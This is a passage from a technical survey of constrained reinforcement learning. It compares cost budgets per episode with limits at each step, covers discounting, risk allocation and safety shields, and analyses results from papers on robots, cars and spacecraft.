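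Moghimi and Ávila Pires also argue against discounting the running total. Dividing by γ at each step inflates early costs, by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps when γ = 0.99, and the agent would have to learn to act across this whole range. Their own method did much worse with discounted tracking. They describe Sauté as tracking a discounted total. This fits Sauté's general formula, but Sootla and his co-authors set γ to 1 in their experiments.

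The most informative experiment compares five versions of the agent on CarGoal1, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals and should avoid hazards. The budget is 25, and each row of the table covers five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

| Limit | Agent sees running total | Budgets used in training | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
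|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | Yes | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | Yes | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | Yes | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess | Yes | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The first three agents kept to the expected budget and did the task well, yet each exceeded 25 in roughly a third of its episodes. Showing the agent its running total didn't change this, because an expected budget gives it no reason to stop at 25. Switching to fixed budgets cut the share of episodes over the limit from 32.6% to 0.7% and lowered the reward by 18%.

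These results make the earlier failures on navigation look less general. In Tetteh and Fleming's few runs on PointGoal1, a similar task with a simpler robot, showing the agent its remaining budget didn't control the worst episodes. On CarGoal1, the combination of a different objective, better cost predictions and extensive tuning brought breaches below 1%. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of each, and even a breach rate of 0.7% doesn't meet an every-episode budget, which requires zero. The agent also achieved this reliability by leaving most of its budget unused, with an average cost of 2.9, barely a tenth of the limit.

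Across sixteen navigation tasks, the version with random training budgets earned more than every comparison method, including Sauté versions of standard algorithms. Moghimi and Ávila Pires concede that part of this advantage comes from their agent's way of predicting costs, which the other methods lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Sauté's penalty made the Sauté versions do worse.

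The method extends to several budgets, a case that Sootla and his co-authors left open. CarGoal2 has separate costs for entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while an agent with one pooled budget earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Separate budgets made the limits more precise, but the agent could still exceed them. When all three budgets were zero, it incurred a total cost of 4.3 and earned no reward.

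### The price of certainty

Sootla and his co-authors accept that a limit that must hold with probability one can be too restrictive for some applications. In the ten-step game, the loss from enforcing such a limit depends strongly on the size of the budget.

| Budget B | Best reward if the average is at most B | Best reward if every episode is at most B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 31% |
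| 2 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 7% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 1% |

Under the expected budget, the agent takes every large prize and uses the rest of its allowance on small ones. Under the every-episode budget, it takes small prizes only when it has at least as many hits left as steps. With B = 1, it often has to give up a second large prize. With B = 3, it rarely has to give up any large prize, because only 1.3% of episodes contain more than three. A designer who can raise the budget a little may therefore be able to keep every episode within it while losing almost no reward, but a designer limited to one hit loses much more.

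Chance can create a more serious difficulty, because the agent may be unable to prevent some harm. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 moves a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bump that the robot can't prevent. Its budget is three bumps a day. If it always drives all day, it exceeds the budget on about four days in a million. To stay within the budget in every episode, it only has to park after its third bump. This happens on about 150 days in a million, so the robot loses very little driving time. But parking works only if no bumps can happen while the robot is parked. If a passer-by may occasionally walk into it, no policy can guarantee three bumps or fewer. Raising the budget to ten doesn't help, because a day with eleven bumps is still possible.

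A sensible solution is to keep the remaining budget in the state but stop requiring that every episode stay within it. The designer can allow a stated share of episodes to exceed the budget, or allow a small average excess, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires do. The robot can then satisfy the limit, and parking after its third bump still helps it do so.

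## The case for limits at each step

An agent with a budget can choose when to commit its violations, whether the budget applies to the average episode or to every episode. People who favour limits at each step object to that freedom. They argue that one unsafe act may be enough to cause an accident, and that good behaviour at other steps should not offset it. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives the examples of a power grid that must not black out, a car that must not crash, and a robot that a single bad action could damage.

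Sometimes nearly all the danger in an episode lies in one moment. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris by pressing its two arms against opposite faces. They argue that a limit on expected total cost can't guarantee safety at the instant of impact, when the spacecraft is most vulnerable. Any budget above zero allows some excess force, and the agent may apply all of it in that instant.

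### Violations that cannot cancel

Xiong and colleagues build this view into their measure of harm. They set a threshold τ for the cost at each step and define the violation at that step as max(c − τ, 0), so a step below the threshold counts as zero and cannot offset a violation at another step. The step-wise violation is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and an episode has one step with a cost of 1 and nine with a cost of 0.4. The differences from the threshold add up to 0.5 − 9 × 0.1 = −0.4, so the nine mild steps more than offset the bad one. The step-wise violation is still 0.5, because only the bad step exceeds the threshold.

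This cancelling is the same as an unspent budget. An average of 0.5 over ten steps is a total of 5, and the episode used 4.6. Whether the exchange is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. If it measures fuel, the agent saved 0.1 at each mild step and could burn it later. If it measures the pressure in a boiler relative to its bursting point, nine steps of low pressure don't make the tenth safer.

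The step-wise violation is also a total, since it adds up excesses over all steps and training episodes. Xiong and her co-authors accept only policies that never enter a state above the threshold, which amounts to a budget of zero excess in every episode. They therefore disagree with defenders of budgets about what should count as a cost and how much of it to allow, but they agree that costs can be added up.

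The SUCBVI algorithm starts by treating every state as safe. It marks a state as unsafe once its observed costs are clearly above the threshold, then works backwards to mark states from which every action may lead to a marked one. The agent takes the most rewarding action among those that avoid marked states. With S states and T steps of training, the bound on accumulated violation grows roughly as √(ST), so four times as much training at most doubles it. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the bound stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

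Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns reasonably well in all environments must incur a violation of order √(ST) in some of them. An agent that doesn't know which states are unsafe has to enter some of them to find out. Shi and colleagues' agent keeps to a hard limit from the first episode, but only because it starts with a safe policy and knows which states can follow each action.

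In a grid with 25 states, the rewards of SUCBVI approached the best that an agent can earn without entering unsafe states. Three algorithms for expected budgets settled on policies that still entered them occasionally. Each step in an unsafe state counted as 1, and the threshold was 0.5 for all the algorithms. A threshold of 0.5 on each step rules out unsafe states, but on the expected total it permits an average of one unsafe step every two episodes, so the difference follows from the limits themselves. A comparison with an expected budget of zero would have been more informative.

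### Long runs of costly steps

Eckel and colleagues raise a different objection, that totals don't show how costly steps are arranged within an episode. Their full measure divides the longest run of costly steps in an episode by the episode's length. They compute it during training, keep the highest value from each batch of episodes, and average those values over the worst tenth of the batches.

They tested it on Circle2D, a game they designed. The reward rises towards the centre of a circle, but each step inside the circle costs 1. The agent starts on the right, and its best legal route leads around to a corridor cut into the left side. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, extra cutouts can lead the agent into dead ends.

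On that level, CPO and WCSAC (a Lagrangian method that limits the tail cost instead of the average) both incurred a cost at 11% of training steps, so they would seem equally safe by cost rate alone. But in the last third of training, the measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which correspond to 10 and 25 costly steps in a row in a 50-step episode.

CPO's value is the maximum over ten episodes, while WCSAC trained on one episode at a time. A maximum over more episodes tends to be higher, so the larger batches put CPO at a disadvantage, and the result is stronger than it looks. Batch size instead weakens a second comparison, on a robot task from Safety-Gymnasium. SAC-Lagrangian incurred costs at 33% of steps and TRPO-Lagrangian at 17%, yet their late values were 0.21 and 0.58, respectively. TRPO-Lagrangian's batches had 20 episodes, which may explain part of the gap.

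A policy can have a low value and still be unsafe. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden circle. Late in training, its values were about 0.2, the lowest of all five algorithms, because the crossing takes only about nine steps. Its average cost after training was at least 9 on each of these levels, against a limit of 5.

Eckel and colleagues therefore argue well against relying on a total alone, but their case for limits at each step is weaker, because a constant limit also fails to distinguish a long run of violations from scattered ones.

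### Ending the reward after a violation

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits that applied at each step, on quantities such as joint torque and foot impact. They object that the standard constraint includes "a notion of budget", because they want the robot to avoid violations at every step.

In their method, a violation at one step reduces the reward from that step onwards by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. For each limit, δ is a maximum penalty multiplied by the ratio of the violation to the largest recent one. If the maximum is 0.25 and the excess torque is half the largest recent excess, δ is 0.125 and the robot loses 12.5% of its reward from that step onwards. When a step violates several limits, only the largest δ applies.

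In simulation, robots trained under the strictest version, in which any violation ends all future reward, earned nothing. An untrained robot breaks some limit almost constantly, so under this version it hardly ever receives the reward for walking well. Robots trained with the graded penalty earned a reward of 683 and stayed within the torque limits 99.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 92% for a version of P3O, which penalises cost above a budget.

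Even the successful robot exceeded a torque limit about once in 200 steps. The formal constraint allows this because it caps the discounted expected number of steps with a violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a special case of the usual constrained problem. Each step with a violation adds one to the count, so the constraint is an expected budget with a small allowance.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used the same method for their spacecraft and found that it penalises small errors too lightly at contact, when precision matters most. The penalty depends on the size of a violation relative to the largest one anywhere in the task. If the arms may be a metre out of position during the approach, an error of a centimetre at contact brings only 1% of the maximum penalty. They solved this by splitting each such limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that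 applies near contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft then succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

### Dividing what remains by the steps left

Some methods start from a budget and derive limits for single steps. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Timofey Tomashevskiy proposes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, which checks each action of a trained agent before the agent carries it out. The basic threshold is

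τ = remaining budget / (steps left + ε),

where "steps left" includes the present one and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The shield multiplies the threshold by a factor of at most 1, which falls in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action would cost more than the threshold, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

The thresholds below are for an agent that has taken no hits in the ten-step game with B = 1. They omit ε and the traffic factor.

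| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A hit counts as 1 against the budget, so the shield allows it only at the last step, where the average prize is 1.9. With any positive ε, the last threshold is slightly below 1 and the shield never allows a hit. The agent earns nothing, although the budget permits a hit and the best policy earns 6.86.

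A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. With B = 3 and ε again zero, the shield allows hits only in the last three steps, so the agent earns at most 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, while the best policy that never exceeds three hits earns 11.9. In general, the shield allows a hit only if the budget has at least as many hits left as there are steps left. This is the right rule for a prize worth 1, but the shield also applies it to prizes worth 10.

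For an agent that incurs no costs, the ten thresholds in the table add up to 2.93, nearly three times the budget. Tomashevskiy's theorem guarantees that the total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, apart from a small numerical tolerance. These thresholds fail that condition, but the agent still can't exceed the budget. Each threshold is at most the remaining budget, so no admitted action can make the remainder negative. If the agent does incur costs, the later thresholds fall. The total stays within the budget for any non-negative costs, provided the shield knows the cost of an action in advance and always has an alternative that fits.

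The formula works better when costs can be any size. Suppose the agent may take any fraction of a prize for the same fraction of a hit. With a fixed share of 0.1 at each step, it earns 1.9. Under the shield, unused shares stay in the budget, so the agent can skip small prizes and take a larger part of a big one later. The best policy under the shield earns about 3.3, less than half of what the undivided budget allows.

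Tomashevskiy's driving experiments use a graded cost of this kind. It rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles or, on a racetrack, to the edge of the road. The simulations covered merging, motorway driving, intersections and a racetrack, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The table gives average collision rates for a trained agent with and without the shield.

| Task | Without shield | With shield |
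|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Motorway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

The shield cut the average collision rate by 91.6% compared with the same agent without a shield, a DQN (deep Q-network) trained by a standard method. This was the only comparison. A fixed minimum distance or an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier might have worked just as well. The experiments therefore show that filtering actions helps, but not that the remaining budget improves the filter. They also measured proximity risk and minimum distance, but didn't compare the total cost with the budget.

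The gain was also uneven. For merging under the largest traffic changes, the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 without the shield to 0.0198 with it, and the spread of the unshielded rate was more than three times its average. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the number of training runs was limited.

The shield also gives a car that has kept its distance for most of an episode more budget per remaining step, so unless traffic gets worse, the car can drive closer to others near the end. Supporters of per-step limits reject this trade. If closeness matters only because it can lead to a crash, the car's earlier caution doesn't justify driving closer later.

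### Shortening the horizon after a violation

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of ending rewards early. When a step has cost c, their method multiplies the reward for that step and all future rewards by exp(−λc), where λ sets the severity. They interpret this factor as the probability that the agent "survives" the step, although the simulation continues either way.

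Suppose each hit in the ten-step game halves the reward from that step on. The best policy takes every large prize and whatever appears at the last two steps, and averages 2.8 hits. After two hits, the rewards the agent can still earn are worth a quarter as much whether it takes a prize or waits, so it makes the same choice as it would after no hits. No value of λ makes it stop after the first hit. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the method can't reproduce a remaining budget unless the state includes the accumulated cost.

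The survival probability can also hide very bad episodes. If half of the episodes have no hits and the rest have ten, the average survival is just over 0.5 and the average cost is 5. If the bad episodes have a thousand hits instead, the average cost rises to 500, but survival is still about 0.5 because the agent has almost no reward left to lose after ten hits.

The method does suit limits that describe how well a machine is working. Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated human bodies to walk, with limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each step on the ground. Exceeding one of these limits is a sign that the gait is getting worse, and walking gently for a while doesn't make it acceptable to stamp later. On a body with 90 muscles, their best gait was a 62.9% match to human data, compared with 64.6% for a method designed for this task. Their method reached that result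 after 21 million training steps, while the specialised method needed 90 million.

They tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, where the limits are budgets, by converting a budget d into a threshold of d(1 − γ) per step. With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.25, the same share as in the condition from Zhang and colleagues. Since a violation there usually counts as 1, a strict ceiling of 0.25 would forbid all violations, so the threshold makes sense only as an average rate.

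The conversion is exact only if the accumulated costs follow a particular exponential distribution. Costs in running and walking tasks such as HalfCheetah and Ant came closest to that distribution. The clearest mismatch was in CarButton, where a simulated car has to press the right buttons. With λ fixed, the CarButton agent either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

On PointGoal, both of their algorithms exceeded the budget of 25 after one million steps, but after three million one of them had an average cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1. This fits the suspicion that some of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation runs, which also lasted one million steps, were too short. The spread of 11.4 around the average cost suggests that some of the longer runs still exceeded the budget.

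### Dividing a probability of failure

Control engineers often divide a different quantity among steps, namely the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams (2008) with this method, risk allocation. Suppose a vehicle has to stay clear of a wall for n steps, and the designer accepts a probability Δ that it touches the wall at some point. If the probability of touching it at step t is at most δₜ, and these shares add up to at most Δ, then

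P(failure at any step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ.

The first part of the case is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace one limit on the whole run with separate limits that a controller can handle more easily.

Risk allocation is consistent with the proof that a budget of hits cannot be divided into fixed shares. The probability of failure at a step equals the expected number of failures at that step, and expected numbers can be added across steps.

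How much the bound overstates the risk depends on whether failures occur together. For ten steps that each have a 1% chance of failure, the bound is 10%. If no run can contain two failures, the total risk is also 10%. If the steps are independent, it is 9.6%. If all ten steps fail in the same 1% of runs, it is 1%, and the bound is ten times too high. The bound is exact when the first failure ends the run and δₜ is the probability that the run ends at step t, because no run can then contain two failures.

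A poor division wastes more of the permitted risk. Suppose the vehicle drives through open ground for ten steps, except at step 5, where it passes a wall, and Δ = 0.03. An even division gives each step 0.003, and nine of the ten shares go unused. If the error in the vehicle's position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the vehicle must aim to pass at least 27 cm from the wall. If step 5 gets the whole 0.03, a distance of 19 cm is enough.

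Engineers can find a better division by repeated adjustment. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes the usual procedure, Iterative Risk Allocation:

1. Fix the shares and find the best plan under them.
2. Check which limits actually restrict the plan. In the example, only the one at step 5 does.
3. Reduce the shares of the other limits and give the difference to those that restrict the plan.
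4. Repeat until the plan's cost stops changing noticeably.

In a test with a permitted failure probability of Δ = 0.03, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that the iterative division gave a true failure probability very close to that limit, while the even division gave one far from it. Since the union bound can only overstate the risk, the even division must have kept the risk well below the limit, which is more cautious than necessary.

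Planners can sometimes discard shares of the risk budget without extra optimisation. A vehicle avoids a four-sided obstacle if it is on the outer side of any one face. With two such obstacles and ten steps, an even division splits the risk into 80 parts, although only 20 of the limits matter. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) sets the risk for the irrelevant faces to zero. It also notes that choosing the path and the shares together makes the optimisation problem non-convex, which generally makes it harder to solve.

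Equal divisions remain in use because they are simple. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a model for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides the permitted failure probability equally among three kinds of risk and all future steps, though it says this is not necessarily efficient. With a total of 5% and ten steps, each share is about 0.17%. The model also subtracts the possible error of its risk estimates from each share, so the estimates must be accurate to within 0.17 percentage points. With a hundred steps, they must be accurate to within 0.017 points, and few risk estimates are that precise.

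The iterative procedure resembles the earlier attempt to find the right caps on average hits, because the designer learns the right shares only by solving the planning problem repeatedly. Risk allocation is also designed for events that should not happen at all. A character that can survive three hits fails at the fourth, and the probability of a fourth hit at any step depends on how many hits came before, so the designer has to keep count of the hits again.

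### Which harms need a limit at each step

If a single violation is the accident, the two sides agree, because a budget of zero in every episode already bans violations at each step. The complaint about crashes and blackouts is a good argument against an expected budget above zero for such events, but it doesn't apply to the budget of a character that survives three hits.

A limit at each step may be too weak when no policy can reduce the probability of an accident to zero, which is often the case. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, and the limit allows each one a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. An hour's drive has 36,000 decisions, so the probability of a crash can reach about 3.5%. Passengers care about the risk of the whole trip, so the designer has to start with a limit on that risk and work out what it allows at each step.

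Limits at each step are clearly right when staying below the limit at one moment does not make it acceptable to exceed it at another. This is true of the walking bodies, and of a motor that breaks above a certain torque, however gently it ran before. Such limits are wrong when each hit is survivable and only the total number of hits matters. In the ten-step game, the shield's version of such a limit reduces the reward from 6.86 to 1.9 or less and prevents none of the harm that the budget was meant to prevent.

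Many machines need both a limit at each step and a budget for the whole episode. An electric delivery robot may have a motor that breaks above a certain torque and a battery that must last until the evening. A torque limit at each step protects the motor, and an energy budget lets the robot save charge on level streets for the hills. If only the day's total torque were limited, the robot could break its motor in the first minute.

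## The period the budget covers: discounting, resets and training

A delivery robot's battery recharges overnight, so its energy budget can start again each morning, but wear on its gears builds up over years. A budget should therefore cover the time until whatever absorbs the harm recovers or is replaced. Learning algorithms often use a different period, sometimes without the designer noticing.

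### How discounting shrinks late hits

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a hit at step 1 counts as 0.99, one at step 100 as 0.37 and one at step 500 as 0.0066. A robot that takes a hit every 40 steps, starting at step 20, takes 25 hits in 1,000 steps. Those hits use up the standard budget of 25 exactly, but their discounted total is about 2.5.

A discounted budget of 25 can permit far more than 25 hits. An agent that takes a hit at every step from the start must stop after 28, but one that avoids hits for the first 137 steps may take one at each of the remaining 863. Lowering the budget to 2.5 still doesn't limit the agent to 25 hits. It allows only two hits in the first ten steps, but an agent that takes hits only at the end may take more than 600.

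In the ten-step game, discounting lets an agent that must keep every episode within B = 1 take two hits if they come late enough. With γ = 0.9, hits at the last two steps count 0.39 and 0.35, so the agent may take both. A hit at step 1 counts 0.9 and leaves too little budget for another. The best policy under this limit takes two hits whenever no large prize appears in the first four steps, which happens in 66% of episodes. It earns 8.0 on average instead of 6.9. A character that dies at its second hit would die in all of those episodes, although the discounted total never exceeds 1. Sauté RL's general formula has the same effect, because dividing by γ makes the unused budget grow at every step.

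Discounting is correct if the task may stop at any moment. Suppose that before each step the task has a 1% chance of ending, whatever the agent does. Step t then happens with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the discounted total is the expected number of hits before the end. Such a task lasts 99 steps on average. The same discount factor is a poor fit for an episode that always lasts 1,000 steps.

Some papers define a discounted limit but illustrate it with an undiscounted count. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) bounds the expected discounted cost, but one map in its test game, RiverGrid, limits the agent to five steps in cold water. If the discount factor γ were 0.99, an agent that first waited 15 steps on the bank could stay in the water for a sixth step, because the six steps would count as 4.98. The discounted limit would allow this extra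 step even though waiting does not make the cold easier to survive.

### Where one budget ends and the next begins

A per-episode budget resets with each episode, so the total harm it allows depends on where the designer draws the boundaries. If we cut the ten-step game into two episodes of five steps and leave B at 1, the agent may take two hits in ten steps. It then earns 9.4 on average, compared with 6.9 under a single budget of one hit and 10.2 under a single budget of two. The cut is reasonable if the character regains its health after step 5, but not if the simulator merely restarts there, because the allowance then doubles without any recovery to justify it.

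Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, study a budget that never starts again. In their knapsack setting, the agent has a hard limit on its total cost over all K episodes of training. Their algorithm divides this total equally among the episodes, but holds only the expected cost of each episode to its share. It also keeps a reserve. With a total budget of T, each policy has to satisfy

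E[C] ≤ (1 − ε) T / K

according to the agent's current estimates, where ε is the share held in reserve.

The reserve covers mistakes made while learning. The algorithm deliberately underestimates how much of the budget rarely tried actions use, so that the agent explores them, and some use more than estimated. Brantley et al. prove that the average excess per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so the total excess grows roughly in proportion to √K. If the total excess is at most 500 hits over 10,000 episodes and T is 10,000 hits, a reserve of 5% is enough, and the agent plans for 0.95 hits per episode. With high probability it stays within the total budget, and if T is large compared with √K, it gives up little reward.

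They tested the algorithm only with expected budgets per episode because they knew of no benchmark for the knapsack setting. On two small grid worlds, it needed far fewer episodes to learn than two earlier methods and incurred much less cost during training.

A hard limit over a long period behaves much like an expected budget. Suppose an agent that already knows the ten-step game may take 1,000 hits in total over 1,000 episodes. It can take every large prize until it has used all its hits. The number of large prizes averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30, so on average the agent has to give up about 12 of them. It loses 1.2% of its reward this way, compared with 31% under a limit of one hit in every episode.

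A training budget also does little to limit violations after training. McMahan and Zhu point out that the final policy need not satisfy any constraint. The agent could stay within the budget and still end training with a policy that takes ten hits per episode.

Another approach gives each episode its own budget and ends the episode when the agent exceeds it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) shows how this differs from an expected budget. With a budget of 0.5, one action always uses 0.5, while another uses 0.5 on average but sometimes uses nothing and sometimes exceeds the budget. Both are equally acceptable under an expected budget, but the second may end the episode early when each episode has its own budget. In another example, the best action depends on the remaining budget. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*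 (2021) adds that the state should also include the number of steps left, as in the ten-step game.

Ending the episode may not deter the agent. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it has already collected, which can make unsafe actions attractive. In the ten-step game with B = 1, suppose the second hit ends the episode but the agent keeps the prize for that hit. The agent is then in the same situation as with a budget of two hits, so the best policy earns 10.2 and exceeds the budget of one hit in every episode. Ending the episode works here only if the agent also loses the second prize. It then has no reason to take the second hit and earns 6.9 within its budget.

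### Saving safety for later exploration

Episodes can also share an allowance for poor performance. Suppose a company replaces a reliable control program with a learning agent and accepts a lower reward while the agent learns. The old program earns 50 per episode on average, and the company requires at least 45. If the requirement applies to the total over many episodes, nine episodes with the old program build up a surplus of 45, so the agent can earn nothing in the tenth and still meet the requirement.

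*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by requiring every policy used in training to have an expected reward above the minimum. At each step, its algorithm, StepMix, follows a new, exploratory policy with a certain probability and the old policy otherwise. The algorithm chooses this mixture so that even a pessimistic estimate of the mixture's reward meets the requirement. As the estimates improve, the agent can rely more on the new policy.

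Li and colleagues prove that the extra reward lost under the stricter rule does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss is larger when the company tolerates only a small drop below the old program.

Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not be damaged while learning to walk. But their guarantee concerns expected reward, so it doesn't limit the harm in any single run.

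### Looser limits in training

Shperberg and his co-authors study cases where the limit can safely be higher in training than in deployment. Their example is rescue workers who can spend only three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in, but can practise for up to 15 minutes in warmer water. In their formal model, the two phases have the same states, actions, rewards and costs, and only the limit changes. The training limit can even be infinite in a simulator, where no one gets hurt.

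The example works because a minute in warm water does less harm than a minute in cold water, so fifteen minutes of practice and three minutes of rescue use up the same tolerance. If the workers practised in freezing water, a limit of 15 minutes would kill them. A designer who relaxes the limit while training a real machine has to check that the hits in training are milder than those in deployment, or that the machine can be repaired before deployment.

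Their method, the Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), starts with the loose limit and tightens it during training. The simplest schedule lowers the limit by the same amount in each episode. For the rescue workers, this would bring the limit to nine minutes halfway through training. An exponential schedule would have lowered it to about 7.5 minutes by then, and a cosine schedule, which tightens slowly at first, to 11.5.

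On one RiverGrid map, the agent must cross five river tiles to reach its goal and may spend at most five steps in the water. Agents trained under that limit from the start, with either CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, learned to stay where they were. A single wasted step in the water breaks the limit, so an agent that is still exploring has little chance of finding the one acceptable crossing. Agents trained with either algorithm found that crossing under any of the three schedules.

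On a second map, the agent may enter only one river tile and has to take a dry route around the water. The schedules made results worse here, because the agents learned to cross the river while the limit was loose and kept crossing it after the limit tightened. Agents trained under the strict limit found the dry route. Shperberg and colleagues therefore added a dynamic schedule, which tightens the limit only when the agent's rewards and costs have stopped changing much and its costs are within the current limit. If the agent has settled on a policy that exceeds the limit, the program adds random noise to its actions so that it tries something else. With this schedule, both algorithms learned the dry route.

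The larger tests used a simulated car in three crowded Safety Gym tasks. Each run lasted ten million steps, and the deployment limit applied throughout the last 5%. The table shows how much more reward the agents earned than agents trained under the deployment limit from the start. Each range covers the three tasks, with five runs per combination.

| Schedule | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
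|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The largest percentage gains may partly reflect how little reward the comparison agents earned, since even a small increase over a low reward is a large percentage. But the gains appeared on every task, and the PPO-Lagrangian agents still met the deployment limit at the end. The CPO agents exceeded it, as CPO usually does, with or without a schedule that started with a looser limit.

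The extra reward came with more violations during training. For CPO with a linear schedule, Shperberg and colleagues bound the total expected cost by the number of episodes times the average of the starting and final limits, plus an error term for each update. Without the error terms, 1,000 practice sessions that go from 15 minutes to three would allow 9,000 minutes in the water, compared with 3,000 under a constant limit of three. A designer with a total budget for training could calculate the starting limit from it. For a total of 6,000 minutes and a final limit of three, the starting limit would be nine. In practice this bound is weak, because it adds up CPO's permitted excess over every update, and that excess is already very large for a single update.

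### Spending a probability of failure

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the term "safety budget" for the probability of failure that a designer tolerates. The agent uses up this budget by relying on uncertain measurements, even if no accident follows, so the budget is not a count of hits.

One example is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. A shield checks whether the train could still brake in time if it accelerated for one more second, and applies the brakes if it could not. When the shield assumes the steepest possible slope, the train brakes much too early. Sensor readings can justify a less cautious assumption, but they contain noise, so each new estimate has some probability of being wrong. The shield subtracts that probability from the budget. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops making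 such estimates and relies on what it has already established.

A larger budget lets the shield leave a smaller margin for error. For a single reading with normally distributed noise, an error probability of 10⁻⁷ requires a margin of 5.2 standard deviations, while a probability of 0.1 requires only 1.3. Feng and colleagues trained agents with different budgets per episode and measured the reward afterwards. The table gives averages over three runs, with the number of training crashes in brackets.

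| Task | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, noisy sensor | 10.2 (124) | 9.4 (0.3) | 9.4 (0) | 9.1 (0) | 8.6 (0) |
| Train, precise sensor | 9.4 (0) | 9.1 (0) | 9.3 (0) | 9.1 (0) | 9.3 (0) |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 4.4 (0.3) | 4.2 (0) | 4.6 (0) | 4.2 (0) | 4.1 (0) |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 10.1 (0) | 8.9 (0) | 8.4 (0) | 6.6 (0) | 6.0 (0) |

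The budget had a clear effect in two of the four tasks. The aircraft gained most from a larger budget and did not crash at any budget level. It can avoid drastic manoeuvres if it has enough evidence that the other aircraft is following the collision-avoidance rules, and a larger budget reduces the evidence it needs. For the train with a noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 made the shield almost useless: the train crashed 124 times in training, compared with 94 times for an agent with no shield. The train with a precise sensor had little to gain from a larger budget because its estimates were already good.

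In a fifth task, a train learned on one fixed track with a single budget for all of training. Its reward stayed between 6.8 and 7.0 for total budgets from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and it never crashed. A budget of 1 allows even certain failure, so the guarantee cannot explain the absence of crashes at that budget.

The budgets in the table reset each episode, so the permitted risk adds up across episodes. Training on the train tasks lasted 400,000 steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so there were at least 4,000 episodes. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the guarantee allows an average of 400 crashes over 4,000 episodes. With a budget of 10⁻⁷, it limits the probability of any crash in those episodes to 0.04%. But over a million episodes in deployment, the same budget allows a 10% chance of at least one crash.

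## Learning an unknown budget from judgements of whole episodes

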